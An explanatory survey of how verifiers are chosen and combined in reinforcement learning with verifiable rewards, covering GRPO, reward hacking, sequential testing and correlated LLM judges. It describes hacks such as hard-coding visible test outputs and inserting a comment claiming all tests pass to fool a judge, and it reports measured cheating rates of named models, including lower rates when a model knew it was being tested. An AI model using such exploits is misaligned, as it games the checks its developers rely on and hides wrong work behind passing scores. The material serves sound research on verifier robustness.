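# Choosing which checks to run on AI outputs: cost savings and the openings for reward hacking

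## Which checks score a model's answer, and why not run them all?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, mainly mathematics and programming. The model answers each question several times, an automatic check scores every answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A check is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an answer; many papers call it a "verifier". The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for the later stages of training a language model. Earlier methods scored answers with a second model that imitated human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a checking function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for any other.

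Checks vary in price and in how easily a wrong answer gets past them. Compiling a program takes a moment but establishes very little. An expert who reads the program can establish a great deal, but too slowly to keep up with the thousands of answers that training produces. Developers therefore tend to run an inexpensive check on every answer and a better one on a selection. Routing means deciding, for each answer, which checks to run and when to stop. It can save most of the cost of checking. However, training pushes the model towards whatever earns reward, including wrong answers that the inexpensive check accepts.

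### From a check to a reward

Researchers call the model in training the policy, and each answer it produces during training a rollout. The usual training method in RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO collects a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each reward with the others in the group. The result of the comparison is the advantage. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the advantage is a measure of how much better an action is than the average one in the same situation. In GRPO the average comes from the group:

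$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and the mean and standard deviation run over its group.

If the check accepts one rollout in a group of five, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The accepted rollout's reward is 0.8 above the mean, and each of the others is 0.2 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +2 for the accepted rollout and −0.5 for each rejected one. Training raises the probability of the accepted answer and lowers that of the other four in proportion to these advantages. Every token (word fragment) of an answer gets the same advantage, so training reinforces an unnecessary step in the accepted answer as much as the step that solved the problem.

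A rollout's advantage depends on the other rollouts' rewards as well as its own. If four of the five rollouts pass, each pass has an advantage of +0.5 and the failure has −2. If all five pass or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.

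This arithmetic depends only on whether the check accepted each answer. If the one accepted answer in the first group was wrong, it still gets +2, and a correct answer that the check rejected by mistake still gets −0.5. GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the check accepts, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks.

### The menu for a coding task

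If the task is to write a function that returns the *n*-th prime number, the least demanding check is to compile the program. This catches syntax errors, but a program that compiles may still do nothing useful. Some set-ups still give a small reward for compiling. In the LeetCode environment used in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a program gets a reward of 0.5 for compiling and a further 3.0 for passing tests.

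The next check is visible tests, a handful of examples that the model can read while it works, such as that the first prime is 2, the fifth is 11 and the tenth is 29. A full test suite adds many more inputs, including awkward ones, that the model normally can't see. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which measured success rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by as much as 28.9% when its tests were expanded 80-fold.

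Tests only cover behavior that somebody thought to test. A large language model (LLM) acting as judge can compare the program with the request and notice, for example, that it solves a similar but different problem. Human reviewers can do the same, with a better sense of what the person asking wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), written by the developers of the Qwen models, compares these options on three counts: whether a check is practical to run at the scale of training, how much of the real intention it covers, and whether it holds up against a model that is optimizing against it. In the team's judgment, unit tests (small automatic tests of a program's behavior) scale well and are fairly hard to game, but cover little of the intention. LLM judges cover more and still scale, but a stronger model can exploit them. Human experts cover the intention well and are hard to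 game, but cannot keep up with the volume.

So a more expensive check is not always a better one. A judge may cost more than a few tests and be easier to fool; Gupta and Joshi mention judges that approved an answer consisting of a single colon. "Cheap check" and "strong check" are best read as roles within a pair. The cheap check costs less but can let a wrong answer through, while the strong check costs more and is a more accurate measure of correctness. Li and colleagues use the problem's real test suite as the strong check, but the same suite could be the cheap check in a project with expert reviewers on call.

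The strong check can also be wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perfectly accurate check is often too expensive to use in training, and sometimes technically impossible. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey inspected programs that a benchmark's original tests had accepted but a longer suite had rejected, and found that only about half of them were wrong.

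### Two kinds of mistake, and why repetition matters

A check makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer, and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Which mistake is more common depends on the check. Rules that compare a final answer with a key tend to reject right answers written in a different form, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one such rule had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, according to Gupta and Joshi. An LLM judge on the same problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones.

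Comparing checks by such rates alone is roughly sound when their mistakes are random. Suppose a check accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, purely by chance. Right answers then earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7 (1 − 0.2 − 0.1), but it still favors right answers, and the random errors average out over many groups. Training can work despite many such mistakes. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of its questions reached 72.02% on MATH-500, against 75.85% with clean rewards. But another model collapsed at 30%, and with a fixed training budget, random mistakes can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning.

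Egashira and colleagues call an error systematic when it depends on the question and the answer, for instance when a check accepts anything that contains a certain keyword. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem succeeds 30% of the time, for an average reward of 0.3, while an answer with the keyword always passes and earns 1. In any group that contains both kinds of answer and at least one failure, the keyword answers have a positive advantage, so the policy learns to produce more of them. This raises the check's false-positive rate, whereas a random error rate would stay the same.

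A low error rate measured before training is therefore weak reassurance. A flaw that affects one answer in a thousand at first may affect most of them later, if the policy triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. In controlled arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false positives halted progress early or destroyed the model's ability altogether, in some cases even when their initial rate was very low.

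Systematic false negatives usually do less harm because the policy can learn to avoid them. One model in those experiments began answering in Chinese because the check rejected correct answers in English. This teaches the model an odd habit and wastes training, but its answers can still be right.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as models converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward. In the prime-number task, for example, the model writes a function with a three-line table that returns 2 for 1, 11 for 5 and 29 for 10, instead of computing primes. The function passes all the visible tests but can't return the seventh prime. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, lists this kind of hard-coding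 among the ways current agents cheat.

A hack is an answer that passes the check that scored it but fails the intended task. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use essentially this definition. It doesn't depend on motive, so an unintentional bug that slips past the tests also counts. The Qwen Team reserve "reward hacking" for cases in which the model actively exploits an opening, such as fetching the published solution from the internet. The distinction matters for judging a model's character but not for the training update, because the reward is 1 either way. Moya and colleagues conclude that the average reward can rise while the share of correct answers falls.

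Current models still commonly cheat on tasks, though rates vary widely. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports Gray Swan's figures of 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

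The low figures deserve some caution because they depend on the test. On a different benchmark, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one scenario built to tempt the model, Fable's rate fell from 34% to 7% when it was told in the prompt that the environment was a benchmark of agent behavior. Peralice calls these results very tentative. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts cheating with an automated monitor that can miss cases, so it treats its own totals as lower bounds. Instructions also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six leading models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work.

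All of these rates are for finished models. During training, the checks that score a policy also affect how it changes.

### What checking costs

Running the strong check on every rollout is the obvious defense, but an invented example shows why developers hesitate to do it. Suppose one training step produces 256 rollouts, as in two experiments by Li and colleagues, one using 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each and the other 32 prompts with 8 each. Suppose also that the cheap check costs 1 unit per rollout, the strong check costs 20, and half the rollouts pass the cheap check. Auditing a rollout means running the strong check on it after the cheap check has accepted it.

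| Plan | Cheap checks | Strong checks | Cost in units | Cheap passes without an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks on everything | 256 | 256 | 5,376 | 0 |
| Audit every cheap pass | 256 | 128 | 2,816 | 0 |
| Audit a quarter of cheap passes | 256 | 32 | 896 | 96 |

Over a short run of 40 steps, the first plan costs 215,040 units and the last costs 35,840. Real price ratios vary by project. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, adding a model-based check after a rule-based check lengthened training by 25.7%.

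Switching from the first plan to the second saves almost half the money, and loses nothing if the cheap check never rejects a correct answer. Both Li and colleagues and Moya and colleagues assume this in their analyses. The assumption fails when the cheap check is an overly strict answer-matching rule, and then the rejected answers are the ones that need checking again. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. For programs scored by a few tests, wrong acceptances are the greater worry, so it makes more sense to spend the money on auditing the programs that pass.

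The third plan costs exactly a sixth of the first, but it misses some hacks. Suppose that 16 of the 128 answers that pass the cheap check are hacks. Auditing a random quarter of the passes catches 4 of them on average. The other 12 are among the 96 passes that nobody audits. They keep a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, which makes the next version of the policy slightly more likely to produce similar hacks. The cheap check's own records can't help find those 12. Moya and colleagues prove that, without outside information about correctness, the training record looks the same whether or not the accepted answers include hacks.

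## When can checking stop, and which check should come next?

Instead of relying on one strong check to catch wrong answers, a developer can call an imperfect check several times, or call several imperfect checks, and combine the results. An LLM judge may give different verdicts on the same answer, so a second call can catch a mistake that the first one missed. Every call costs money, so the developer needs rules for when to stop and which check to call next. Statisticians worked out both rules between 1945 and 1959 for factory inspection and scientific experiments. The rules are very efficient when each result is independent evidence. But different LLM judges often make the same mistakes, and then checking can stop early with far less certainty than the rules imply.

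### Wald's test

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945 as a method for quality control in manufacturing. Instead of fixing a sample size in advance, an inspector examines items one at a time and stops as soon as the results are clear enough. For one answer and one check that the developer can call repeatedly, the test has four steps:

1. State two hypotheses, that the answer is correct and that it is wrong, and find out how often the check passes each kind of answer.
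2. Start a running total at zero. After each call, add the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of that result if the answer is correct, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong.
3. Choose the tolerated rate of wrong acceptances, α, and of wrong rejections, β. These two numbers set an upper and a lower threshold.
4. Accept the answer if the total reaches the upper threshold, reject it if the total reaches the lower one, and otherwise call the check again.

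With natural logarithms, the total after $n$ results $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the two thresholds are:

$$L_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{correct})}{P(x_i \mid \text{wrong})}, \qquad \text{upper} = \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{lower} = \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

The test accepts an answer only when the likelihood ratio reaches the upper threshold, (1 − β)/α. Every sequence of results that ends in acceptance is therefore at least that many times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one. Since the test accepts correct answers about 1 − β of the time, it can accept wrong ones at most about α of the time. The same argument in reverse gives the lower threshold.

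In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof applies when there are exactly two hypotheses, each fixing the check's pass rate, every call is an independent draw at that rate, and all calls go to the same check and cost the same. The theorem covers only the average, so a borderline answer can take many calls, and most practical versions cap the number.

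### A worked example

Suppose an LLM judge passes 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the developer tolerates accepting 1% of wrong answers and rejecting 5% of correct ones. The upper threshold is log(0.95/0.01), about 4.55, and the lower one is log(0.05/0.99), about −2.99. A pass adds log(0.95/0.30), about 1.15, and a fail adds log(0.05/0.70), about −2.64.

| Results so far | Running total | Next step |
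|---|---|---|
| Three passes | 3.46 | Call again |
| Four passes | 4.61 | Accept |
| One fail | −2.64 | Call again |
| Two fails | −5.28 | Reject |
| One fail, then six passes | 4.28 | Call again |
| One fail, then seven passes | 5.43 | Accept |

Adding up the probabilities of all possible sequences gives a wrong-acceptance rate of 0.9% and a wrong-rejection rate of 1.0%. Both are inside the limits because the total usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing exactly on it. A correct answer takes 4.8 calls on average, and a wrong one takes 3.2. Meeting the same limits with a fixed number of calls would take seven calls for every answer, with at least six passes required for acceptance.

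The saving can be larger when each call carries little information. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* that the best fixed plan costs four times as much as the best sequential one in the limit where single verdicts are barely informative and the error tolerance is tiny. A fixed plan must include enough calls for the unlucky cases, so the developer pays for that many calls on the easy cases too.

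The 1% limit applies to the share of wrong answers that the test accepts, which can differ a lot from the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If 900 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the test may accept 9 of them along with 95 of the 100 correct ones, so almost 9% of the accepted answers would be wrong. A developer who knows that most answers are wrong can include this in the starting total. Li, Liang and colleagues do this, and stop checking once the probability of a mistaken verdict on the current answer falls below a limit.

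### When every call has the same blind spot

Four passes are enough in the example because a wrong answer has only a 0.8% chance of passing four times in a row. That figure is 0.30 to the fourth power, which is valid only if a wrong answer still has a 30% chance of passing each call after it has passed the earlier ones.

Suppose instead that the judge always accepts a program with a comment saying all tests passed, that 10% of wrong answers contain such a comment, and that the other wrong answers pass 22% of the time. The judge still passes 30% of wrong answers overall, so a trial with one call per answer would give the same figures as before. But every wrong answer with the comment passes four times and is accepted. The wrong-acceptance rate is therefore just over 10%, ten times the tolerated rate.

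Lowering the tolerance from 1% to 0.01% doesn't help. It raises the upper threshold to 9.16, which takes eight straight passes to reach, and the answers with the comment get all eight. The guarantee doesn't hold because the calls are not independent. The 10% could also grow during training, as could any systematic error that a policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends more on whether a policy can learn to trigger the error than on how common the error is.

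Dependence that fades does less damage than a permanent blind spot. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) applies Wald's test to debates in which several models discuss a question and an LLM judge scores their agreement after each round. In simulations with both error tolerances set at 5%, error rates were below 2% when successive scores were independent and rose to about 7% when the correlation between one round and the next was 0.6. That correlation fades over later rounds, so further scores still bring new evidence.

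Morandi's trials with real models also show that the test can cost more than a fixed debate when the judge's scores carry no information. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the test stopped after an average of 4.06 model calls, against 15 for a fixed five-round debate, and its accuracy was 97%, against 99% for the debate. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the judge gave similar scores whether the debaters had agreed on a right or a wrong option. The running total therefore rarely reached either threshold, and 99.5% of the questions ran to the cap of eight rounds, at 2.1 times the cost of the fixed debate. That extra cost makes a useless judge noticeable. A judge with a blind spot is harder to notice, because the answers it wrongly accepts are among the quickest and cheapest to process.

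### Choosing the next check

Another call to the same judge may repeat its mistake, so a different check may be more useful. Herman Chernoff extended Wald's method to this kind of choice in a 1959 paper on the sequential design of experiments. At each step, the experimenter takes the hypothesis that the evidence currently favors and runs the experiment that would most quickly distinguish it from the alternatives.

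With two hypotheses, the measure of an experiment's value is the average amount that one result moves the running total in the right direction. If a check passes correct answers at rate $p$ and wrong ones at rate $q$, this amount for a correct answer is:

$$I_{\text{correct}} = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Statisticians know it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives the amount for a wrong answer.

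The judge from the worked example is lenient and passes nearly all correct answers but also many wrong ones. On average, one call raises the total by 0.96 if the answer is correct and lowers it by 1.50 if it is wrong. A second, strict judge passes 70% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. One call to it raises the total by an average of 1.50 if the answer is correct and lowers it by 0.96 if it is wrong. A pass from the strict judge adds 2.64, so two passes are enough for acceptance, while a fail subtracts 1.15. Chernoff's rule therefore selects the strict judge while the total is positive, to confirm that the answer is correct, and the lenient judge while the total is negative, to confirm that it is wrong.

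Li, Liang and colleagues prove a version of this result for LLMs with different prices and response times. As the error tolerance shrinks, switching between specialists, one for each verdict, comes close to the lowest possible cost, however many models are available. Reaching the exact minimum is much harder and can require every model in the pool. Near a threshold, the best choice depends on whether the next result would be enough to stop. For instance, after three passes from the lenient judge, the total is 3.46, so a pass from any judge that adds at least 1.10 would be enough to stop, even if that judge is less informative on average.

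They also simulated the two-model rule using the measured accuracy, price and speed of 18 LLMs that had judged solutions to university mathematics problems. At strict error limits, and with a cost of waiting proportional to time, the rule generally cost only a few percent more than a benchmark that could use all 18. The simulation drew every verdict independently at the model's measured rate, so it is good evidence that two models are enough when errors are independent, but it doesn't show whether the models' errors are in fact independent.

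### The version used in examinations

Examiners have a similar problem with people. In a computerized adaptive exam, the software chooses each question, or item, in light of the candidate's earlier answers. A common model of an item is the two-parameter response curve, which gives the probability that a candidate of ability θ answers correctly:

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a candidate has an even chance. The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. An item's value for measuring ability is its Fisher information, which for this curve is:

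$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(\theta)\,(1 - P(\theta))$$

For a candidate of average ability, θ = 0, three items might compare like this:

| Item | a | b | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and well matched | 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Blunt | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.06 |
| Sharp but far too hard | 2 | 2 | 1.8% | 0.07 |

Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. Getting the standard error down to 0.5 takes a total of 4, which means 4 items like the sharp one, 64 like the blunt one, or 57 like the one that is too hard. The too-hard item would suit stronger candidates, but nearly every average candidate gets it wrong, so a wrong answer gives little information. Similarly, a test that nearly every program passes, or nearly every program fails, does little to separate good programs from bad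 ones.

Pass/fail exams already use Wald's test to decide when to stop. If the pass mark is 70%, the designer might test the hypothesis that a candidate's true score is 75% against the hypothesis that it is 65%. A correct answer then adds 0.14 and a wrong one subtracts 0.34. With both tolerances at 5%, the thresholds are 2.94 and −2.94, so a candidate passes after 21 correct answers in a row or fails after nine wrong ones. Candidates whose true score is close to 70% could answer every question in the bank without reaching either threshold, so these exams also set a maximum length.

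With Wald's stopping rule, the most useful exam items are those that are most informative at the pass mark, so the same items are best for everyone, whatever their ability.

### Information per unit of cost

When checks differ in price, the natural rule is to run the one that gives the most information per unit of cost. The table applies this rule to four checks with invented pass rates and prices.

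| Check | Passes correct / wrong answers | Cost | Information per unit of cost, if correct | Information per unit of cost, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 95% / 30% | 1 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| Strict judge | 70% / 5% | 1 | 1.50 | 0.96 |
| Full test suite | 99% / 10% | 5 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Human expert | 99% / 1% | 50 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

One verdict from the expert provides 4.5 units of information, more than any other check in the table, but it costs 50 times as much as a call to either judge, so the rule never chooses the expert. It never chooses the test suite either. It chooses the strict judge whenever the evidence favors a correct answer and the lenient judge whenever the evidence favors a wrong one.

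This concentration is a general feature of the rule. The checks' ratios are the same for every answer, and every answer starts from the same total, so every answer goes to the same check first and later calls go to one of the same two. Adding ten more checks changes nothing unless one of them has a better ratio than the checks already being chosen.

This is efficient as long as the pass rates don't change. An exam's best questions leak if they are always used, so exam designers limit how often each one appears. A policy in training can similarly adapt to the two checks that score it, and the ratios then describe answers it no longer produces. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), on stopping rules for LLM evaluations, warns that adaptive choice of items and model drift during an evaluation may each invalidate stopping decisions.

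### How often judges make the same mistake

Repeating a check helps less when the calls share errors, even if the policy doesn't change. In *VSTRESS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated five calls to a check that is wrong 35% of the time and compared the majority verdict with a single call. They then made the last four calls copy the first in a growing share of cases. With no copying, the majority verdict raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on correct and on wrong answers) by 0.11. The gain fell to 0.06 when the calls were copied in about half the cases, and to zero when they were copied in every case.

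The result follows from how the simulation works, so it is not a discovery about LLMs, but it does show how agreement can mislead. As copying increased, the share of cases in which at least four of the five calls agreed rose from 47% to 100%, while the majority answer became less accurate. A stopping rule that treats agreement as evidence of correctness would have stopped sooner and been wrong more often.

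Real judges fall somewhere between independence and copying. A standard way to express how far is the effective number of votes. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of ρ, their combined verdict is worth roughly as much as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine LLMs from seven model families. The models classified how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows or contradicts, and their answers were judged against the majority label of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size could be worth at most about 2.6.

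All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time instead of the expected 99.99%. The panel was 72.0% accurate overall, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. Some of the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the annotators often disagreed. But shared difficulty, measured by that disagreement, accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall relative to independent voting.

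Better models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models were less accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

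The evidence is mixed on whether using judges from different companies reduces the correlation between them. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops, found a clearer difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 configurations were still worth only 2.6 independent votes. But unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed every individual judge, so a panel with few effective votes can still be worth having.

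Independent judges also need to be accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five of the weaker judges to six leading ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best models alone reached 93.3%.

Errors can also be correlated within a GRPO group, where one check scores several answers to the same prompt. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured the errors of rule-based checks on almost 25,000 groups of eight mathematics answers. The correlation within a group was 0.53, so eight scores were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. It was near zero for answers with units and close to 0.7 for answers with square roots, perhaps because a rule that fails to parse a square root in one answer also fails on the others in the group. Differences in difficulty between prompts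 could also produce part of this correlation, and Xin doesn't separate the two causes. Adding more judges to a panel would not directly reduce this correlation, because it is between answers rather than between judges.

### Counting only new evidence

Wald's framework can handle shared errors if the amount each result adds to the total is calculated from its probability given the earlier results. In the blind-spot example, the first pass adds 1.15. A wrong answer that has passed once is more likely than before to contain the reassuring comment, so its chance of passing again is 48% instead of 30%, and the second pass adds only 0.68. The third adds 0.22 and the fourth 0.02. The total peaks at 2.08 and then slowly falls, so no unbroken run of passes from this judge can reach the 4.55 needed for acceptance. A fail followed by five passes can reach it, because the fail proves that the answer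 is outside the blind spot.

The corrected test no longer gives false confidence, and it triggers a different check once the current one has nothing more to add. The correction also changes the value of the next check. A highly accurate judge may be less useful than a weaker one if its errors duplicate those of a judge already called and the weaker one catches different mistakes. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) makes the same point and proposes using a small set of answers with known labels to decide which judges to call and when to stop.

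Hu and colleagues use a formula to choose the next check and decide when to stop. For each check not yet called, their method estimates how much its verdict would add to the existing verdicts, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty in that estimate, and divides by the check's cost. It stops when it is confident enough or when no remaining check is worth its cost. With the same total number of calls, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.654, compared with 0.638 for five calls on each of fewer answers and 0.605 for one call on each of many. These modest gains need independent confirmation because the paper's statistics on dependence between checks conflict. The pair of checks that disagrees most often also has the highest agreement score.

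All these corrections depend on labeled examples in which the blind spot appears. If the labeled set contains no program with the reassuring comment, the estimated probabilities will look just like those of an independent judge. The labels also have to come from something better than the judges, so even a scheme designed to avoid strong checks needs some.

### Stopping early on the wrong measure

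Even a correctly calibrated test measures only what its check records. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) compared ways of testing whether an AI agent's behavior has changed, for example after an update to its model or instructions. The experiment used four language models on online shopping, customer support and programming tasks. The baseline ran the agent 100 times per test and recorded whether each run passed. Wald's test on the same pass/fail results stopped after 22 runs, which cut the average cost by 78%, from 28.7 cents to 6.4 cents.

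The sequential test detected none of the changes in behavior. The 100-run baseline didn't detect any either, so stopping early was not the cause. Every run passed, before and after the changes, and a test based only on the pass rate can't detect a change when that rate stays at 100%. A third method, which summarized each run by features such as its length and pattern of steps, detected 86% of the changes with about 20 runs. Those changes were not necessarily harmful, so 86% is not the rate at which the method catches faults. But the runs did contain evidence of most of the changes, which the pass/fail verdicts left out.

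Reward hacks make this problem more serious. A hack passes the check that scores it, so repeating that check mostly adds passes, and the total quickly reaches the acceptance threshold. The 78% saving in *AgentAssay* was on evidence about the pass rate, which doesn't show whether the passes were hacks. Detecting a hack requires a check that covers something the first one ignores, such as inputs outside the visible tests.

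## Does choosing checks case by case beat one good fixed choice?

A simple alternative to routing is to run the same check, or small set of checks, on every answer. If that fixed choice is good, routing may save nothing more, so routers should be compared with it as well as with running every check. Few studies compare routers with the best fixed choice, and in those that do, the router rarely wins by much. Much of the saving comes from dropping checks that added nothing, which doesn't require a router. Choosing case by case seems to help when the checks have different strengths and the developer knows something in advance, such as the type of task, that indicates which check to use.

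### What a check costs

The time a check takes varies by several orders of magnitude. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reports that an exact-match check, which compares a final answer with a key, took 59 microseconds, a negligible addition to the roughly 17 seconds needed to generate the answer. An LLM judge took 3.16 seconds per call, more than 50,000 times as long as exact match. Some judges are much faster. In *ROUTEAUDIT* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a small LLM took only 0.13 seconds to rate one of its own answers, probably because it only had to produce a yes/no probability instead of a written verdict.

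Test suites can take longer than either. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes a set-up that runs every test for each problem. Its time limit for a program is three times the reference solution's running time, but never less than 10 seconds or more than 30. Most programs presumably finish sooner.

How much time a router could save in training also depends on how long the rest of training takes. Generating the answers usually takes most of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 84% of training time for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 or more. In *Dockerless* (2026), which covers agents that repair software, an attempt took 2,308 seconds on average and scoring it took between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on the check, so even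 the slowest check accounted for only 7.2% of the total.

Scoring can also run while the model is generating other answers. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training on programs with proofs of correctness. Checking one proof could take up to 90 seconds, but the checks overlapped with generation, and lowering the time limit didn't shorten a training step. For open-ended writing, *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) found that a learned reward model lengthened each training step by 8.3%, while simple rules added less than 1%.

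The main exception among these measurements is *JURY-RL* (2026), which checks mathematics answers with Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. Lean added about 200 seconds to a step that otherwise took 100, while an LLM judge added about 80. Lean took this long even though the method checks only the most common answer to each question. The method also stores the results, so the extra time shrinks as questions repeat.

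A router that skipped 90% of the scoring work would shorten training by about 6.5% with the slowest check in *Dockerless*, and would shorten the early steps of *JURY-RL* by 60%. A developer whose checks resemble those in *Dockerless* therefore has little reason to build a router for speed. This conclusion doesn't extend to human review, which none of these set-ups includes.

### Checking a random fraction

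The simplest way to use an expensive check less often is to run it on randomly chosen answers. Khosravi and Huo tested this for a model in use rather than in training. Their system releases an answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and it must first certify that such answers fail the check no more often than an agreed limit. It certifies a threshold by keeping a running total of evidence, much as Wald's test does. If it checks only one answer in ten, it gives each result ten times the weight. This keeps the average correct but makes each result noisier, so the system must draw conclusions more cautiously and certification takes longer.

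With the LLM judge, checking one answer in ten over 2,000 rounds cut judge time from 6,320 seconds to 630. The first certificate arrived after 256 rounds instead of 23. A parallel test used exact match on mathematics problems, with an error limit of 40%:

| Share of answers checked | Rounds to first certificate | Answers released | Runs that ever exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 92.8% | 1 of 20 |
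| One in two | 138 | 86.1% | 3 of 20 |
| One in five | 312 | 70.6% | 6 of 20 |
| One in ten | 705 | 46.7% | 6 of 20 |

The final error rate stayed well below 40% on average at every level of checking, but with fewer checks, more runs went over the limit at some point. This is consistent with the proof behind the method, which allows some excess while the system has released few answers. It would still matter to an operator whose contract has no such allowance. The larger drawback is that a system that checks a tenth as much releases about half as many answers.

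Random checking is a useful baseline because it needs no model of which answers are suspicious. A router that uses the same number of checks should at least outperform it.

### Checking an answer or producing a better one

Money spent on checks could instead pay for more or longer answers. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) examines how to divide computing power between generating more solutions and having a model verify each solution more times. The best results came from increasing the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of verifications per solution.

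Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, trained a router that looks at a model's first answer and decides whether to ask the same model to check it. In this case the check can revise the answer as well as judge it. They compared the router with checking every answer, and also with an option that people often leave out, which is to let the model think for longer in the first place. These are the results on MATH-500:

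| Plan | Accuracy | Answers checked | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 4,096 tokens, no check | 59.0% | 0% | 4,313 |
| Same limit, check every answer | 75.5% | 100% | 8,125 |
| Same limit, router decides | 76.3% | 48.2% | 7,104 |
| Limit of 8,192 tokens, no check | 76.0% | 0% | 5,124 |

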